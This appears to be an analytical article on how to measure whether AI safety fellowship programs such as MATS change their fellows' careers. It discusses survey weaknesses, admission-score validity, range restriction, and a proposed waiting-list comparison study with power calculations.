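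The evaluator called MATS one of the most transparent programs but criticized its 2024 alumni survey for having no comparison group and for combining "possibly" and "probably" into one figure. MATS reported that for 78% of respondents, a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of the 72 respondents (49 people) had published alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to about 38 of those 49. Counting "probably" as a 75% chance and "possibly" as a 25% chance, MATS led to a publication for about 29 people if all 38 chose "probably", but for only about 10 if all chose "possibly".

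The question also covered publications, most often posts on the forum LessWrong. MATS could have led someone to write a post even if that person would have entered the field without the program.

The evaluator gave more weight to another survey result, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The evaluator argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. This is plausible, but being willing to work unpaid for ten weeks doesn't mean that someone could have found a mentor or a job on their own. Their willingness may also show how much they valued the program, or that they had savings.

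### Replies to the audit

Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, replied that the program mainly tries to get strong people into safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to find people no one else would have hired. He argued that the best applicants would take a better option, such as a full-time job at METR, if they had one. That suggests most fellows had no better offer when they started, though some might have had one six months later.

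A program could still be valuable if it only helps people enter the field sooner. If fellows start a safety job one year after applying instead of two, a survey taken after three years would find the same people employed with or without the program, even though the program gave each of them an extra year of work. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months, but MATS didn't report a similar figure for jobs.

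Kidd also wrote that Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, had carried out several detailed investigations of the program's impact and never published them. They may be better than anything public, but other donors and applicants can't check them. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable and said that few people know enough about AI safety to do the work.

A commenter with a background in global health wanted MATS to go further and choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and that the most important results, such as new organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. He also argued that every cohort counts because he expects very powerful AI within a few years. The evaluator answered that a study of past applicants would not require MATS to change any admission decision.

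This is a good answer to Kidd's objection, but the global health commenter pointed out that, with past data, a program could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result were flattering. To prevent this, the evaluator suggested publishing the outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone looks at the data.

Other commenters thought placements were too narrow a measure, because programs also introduce future co-founders to each other and save employers time by screening candidates. One commenter dismissed the exercise, saying that the programs obviously work and should spend their money on improving. But a program will find it hard to improve if it doesn't know which of its parts help. In response to the criticism, ML4Good published an assessment it had previously shown only to a funder, and said it would aim to follow up a comparison group for its next cohort.

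### What alumni say they gained

In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them in job applications. Forty-nine percent said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognize, and 8% said it had not contributed to their progress.

The 2025 survey asked a similar question. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, published by MATS, covers 106 answers, in which 32 people mentioned greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the commentary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials. Skills were the most common single answer, although the other three add up to 75 mentions.

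What the field gains depends partly on how a program helps its fellows. A fellow who learns to design better experiments is more useful to any employer. A stronger résumé may only move a fellow ahead of an equally able candidate, though it can also help an employer notice a good candidate it would have overlooked.

Alumni can report what they learned, but they can't observe the career they would have had without the program. Someone who got a job after MATS may credit the fellowship when a year of independent work would have led to the same job. People also tend to be grateful to a program that paid and housed them. Alumni may also give a program too little credit if they forget that a casual introduction in the office led to a job two years later.

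The answers are more informative when they describe a specific alternative. A founder of Timaeus thought that its research agenda would probably have existed without MATS, but more than a year later. In MATS's 2024 survey, one person said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code, and another thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. A third person said they would probably not have gone into technical research at all, and was less than 70% confident that the change was for the better. These answers are guesses, but they show that a program can change a career without clearly improving it.

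### What admission scores predict

If programs mostly select people who would have succeeded anyway, their admission scores might be expected to predict who does well. The May 2026 analysis that supplied most of MATS's admissions figures also compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. The analysis has no named author but appears to be MATS's own work, since it uses internal records and was meant to help design the Autumn 2026 selection process.

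Applicants in three cohorts took the same coding test from the company CodeSignal. The table gives results from MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. The second column is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted applicant had scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant who was not accepted, which would be 0.50 if scores were unrelated to acceptance. The last column runs from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no relationship.

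| Cohort | Test score and acceptance | Fellows with ratings | Test score and mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants with high test scores were more likely to be admitted, but mentors didn't rate them more highly afterwards. Each cohort is small enough that chance alone could move a correlation by more than 0.2. Together, the three cohorts are compatible with anything from a weak negative to a very slight positive relationship between test scores and mentor ratings among admitted fellows.

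Other application data predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding test with education, background reviews and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The commentary gives the figure as less than 25%, which is wrong for two of them.

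Even the higher figures are probably overstated. The model for Summer 2025 appears to have used about nine measures for 67 fellows, and in a group that small, nine random measures would on average explain about 14% of the variation by chance. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 58 fellows for that cohort instead of 67.

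Mentors scored fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but fellows who scored high on one mostly scored high on the others. Mentors who liked a fellow's work may have rated everything highly. The ratings were also given after three months, so they don't show whether a fellow went on to have a good career.

### Range restriction

The coding test may be more useful than these correlations suggest, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted. Suppose eight applicants take a test, and a mentor could rate all of them after a fellowship:

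| Test score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation between test scores and mentor ratings is 0.97, so the test predicts the ratings very well. But if the program admits only the top three, whom the mentor rates 7, 6 and 7, the correlation among them is zero. The program has used the test to screen out the weaker applicants, and those who remain are too similar for their scores to distinguish them, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

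When a program selects on several qualities, a useful test can even appear to predict worse performance. An applicant with a poor coding score gets into MATS only if something else is impressive, perhaps a strong paper or deep knowledge of alignment. Among those admitted, weaker coders may therefore be better in other ways. This could explain why Summer 2025 fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for their knowledge of AI safety.

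MATS's overall application score was also less predictive among applicants who had already passed a cut based on it. It scored 0.82 at predicting which empirical-track applicants the Summer 2026 mentors would rank, but 0.68 among those who had passed the cut, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (both figures use the same scale as the acceptance column above). The 0.82 is partly automatic, because applicants below the cut never reached the mentors.

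An outside test had the same limitation because all 87 applicants who took it had already passed several stages of selection, according to MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* The test was a five-hour engineering task for a stream run by researchers from AI companies, and applicants' results had almost no correlation (0.05) with their overall scores.

Medicine has a similar problem. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, compared application data with later performance in five emergency medicine training programs and found that the factors used for selection did not correlate with new doctors' performance.

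The MATS data therefore can't show that selection is useless or that it explains the fellows' success, but they do suggest that the program can't rank strong applicants precisely. The audit cites a senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers and found that two of the strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If applicants just above and just below the admission line are so hard to tell apart, those who narrowly missed a place are a useful comparison group.

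### A study of the waiting list

The evaluator proposed a regression discontinuity, which compares the later careers of applicants who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff. This works best when a single score decides who gets in. MATS's final stage has no such score because each mentor ranks their own applicants.

A simpler study would compare people who received offers with people on the waiting list. According to MATS, at least one mentor had ranked everyone in both groups in Summer 2026. MATS would record both lists as they stood on the day of the first offers. Eighteen months later, it would check how many people in each group had full-time, paid work in AI safety, not counting the MATS extension. An outsider would judge each person's job from a description that didn't mention MATS, so that knowing who had been a fellow couldn't affect the result.

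The comparison would keep all applicants in their original groups, even those who declined an offer or later got in from the waiting list. Otherwise MATS could be comparing its most committed applicants with everybody else. MATS would also need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their application data for research.

With about 120 people admitted and 63 on the waiting list, one cohort could detect a gap of about 20 percentage points. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second had safety jobs, the standard error of the difference (its typical error from chance) would be:

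√(0.80 × 0.20 / 120 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 63) ≈ 0.072

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors:

2.8 × 0.072 ≈ 0.20

If the effect were smaller, with true rates of 80% and 70%, a study of one cohort would detect it only about a third of the time. Four cohorts with waiting lists of the same size would be enough to detect a 10-point gap. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could collect that much data in under two years, plus the 18-month wait. If it has kept its older waiting lists, it could start with those.

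Finding no difference would not show that the program has no effect. For example, a result of 80% against 74% in a single cohort would be compatible with anything from a 7-point loss to a 19-point gain.

### What would spoil the comparison

Many people on the waiting list would probably do another fellowship. Some Summer 2026 MATS applicants were also under consideration for the Anthropic Fellows Program, and *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists six links between MATS and ERA. Suppose MATS raises a person's chance of a safety job from 60% to 80%, and other fellowships work just as well. If 30 of the 63 people on the waiting list join one, about 70% of the 63 would find safety jobs. The gap between them and MATS fellows would shrink from 20 points to about 10, which the study would probably fail to detect. The gap would also shrink if some of them got into MATS itself, either from the waiting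 list or in the next cohort.

The smaller gap is useful to a donor deciding whether to fund more MATS places, because it shows what MATS adds when other programs exist, but it would mislead a donor asking whether fellowships in general are worthwhile. To help answer that broader question, the study should record every other program that people join, although those who get into one are not a random sample of the waiting list.

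The two groups also differ from the start. Mentors may have chosen the stronger candidates, which would make the program look more effective than it is. Comparing only the last people admitted with the first people on the waiting list would reduce this bias, but it would also shrink the sample. With 40 people in each group, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect would rise from 20 points to about 28.

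Being on a waiting list may itself affect a career. An applicant who learns that they came close might try harder or mention it to impress an employer, while another might give up. Fellows and waitlisted applicants may also compete for the same jobs. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone on the waiting list, the study records one success and one failure, even though the number of people in the field is unchanged.

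The comparison would also reveal little about the strongest fellows. A commenter who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good thinks that the best three people in a class of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that nobody comparable to them ends up just below the admission line. The evaluator replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. The study could help MATS decide whether to admit 140 people instead of 120, but it wouldn't show how much the program helps a future founder.

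### Asking the employers

Studies of applicants cannot show whether an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. The evaluator found that none of the 17 programs had published anything on this question. 80,000 Hours came closest, reporting 15 placements in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering.

The evaluator suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire a graduate, who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the graduate had not applied. Their answers would be guesses too, but a manager has usually just compared the candidates. If most named a second choice who was nearly as good, the program would mainly be helping its graduates compete. That is likely for junior research jobs, which attract dozens of qualified applicants. A graduate probably adds much more by becoming a research manager at an organization that had been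 unable to fill the post.
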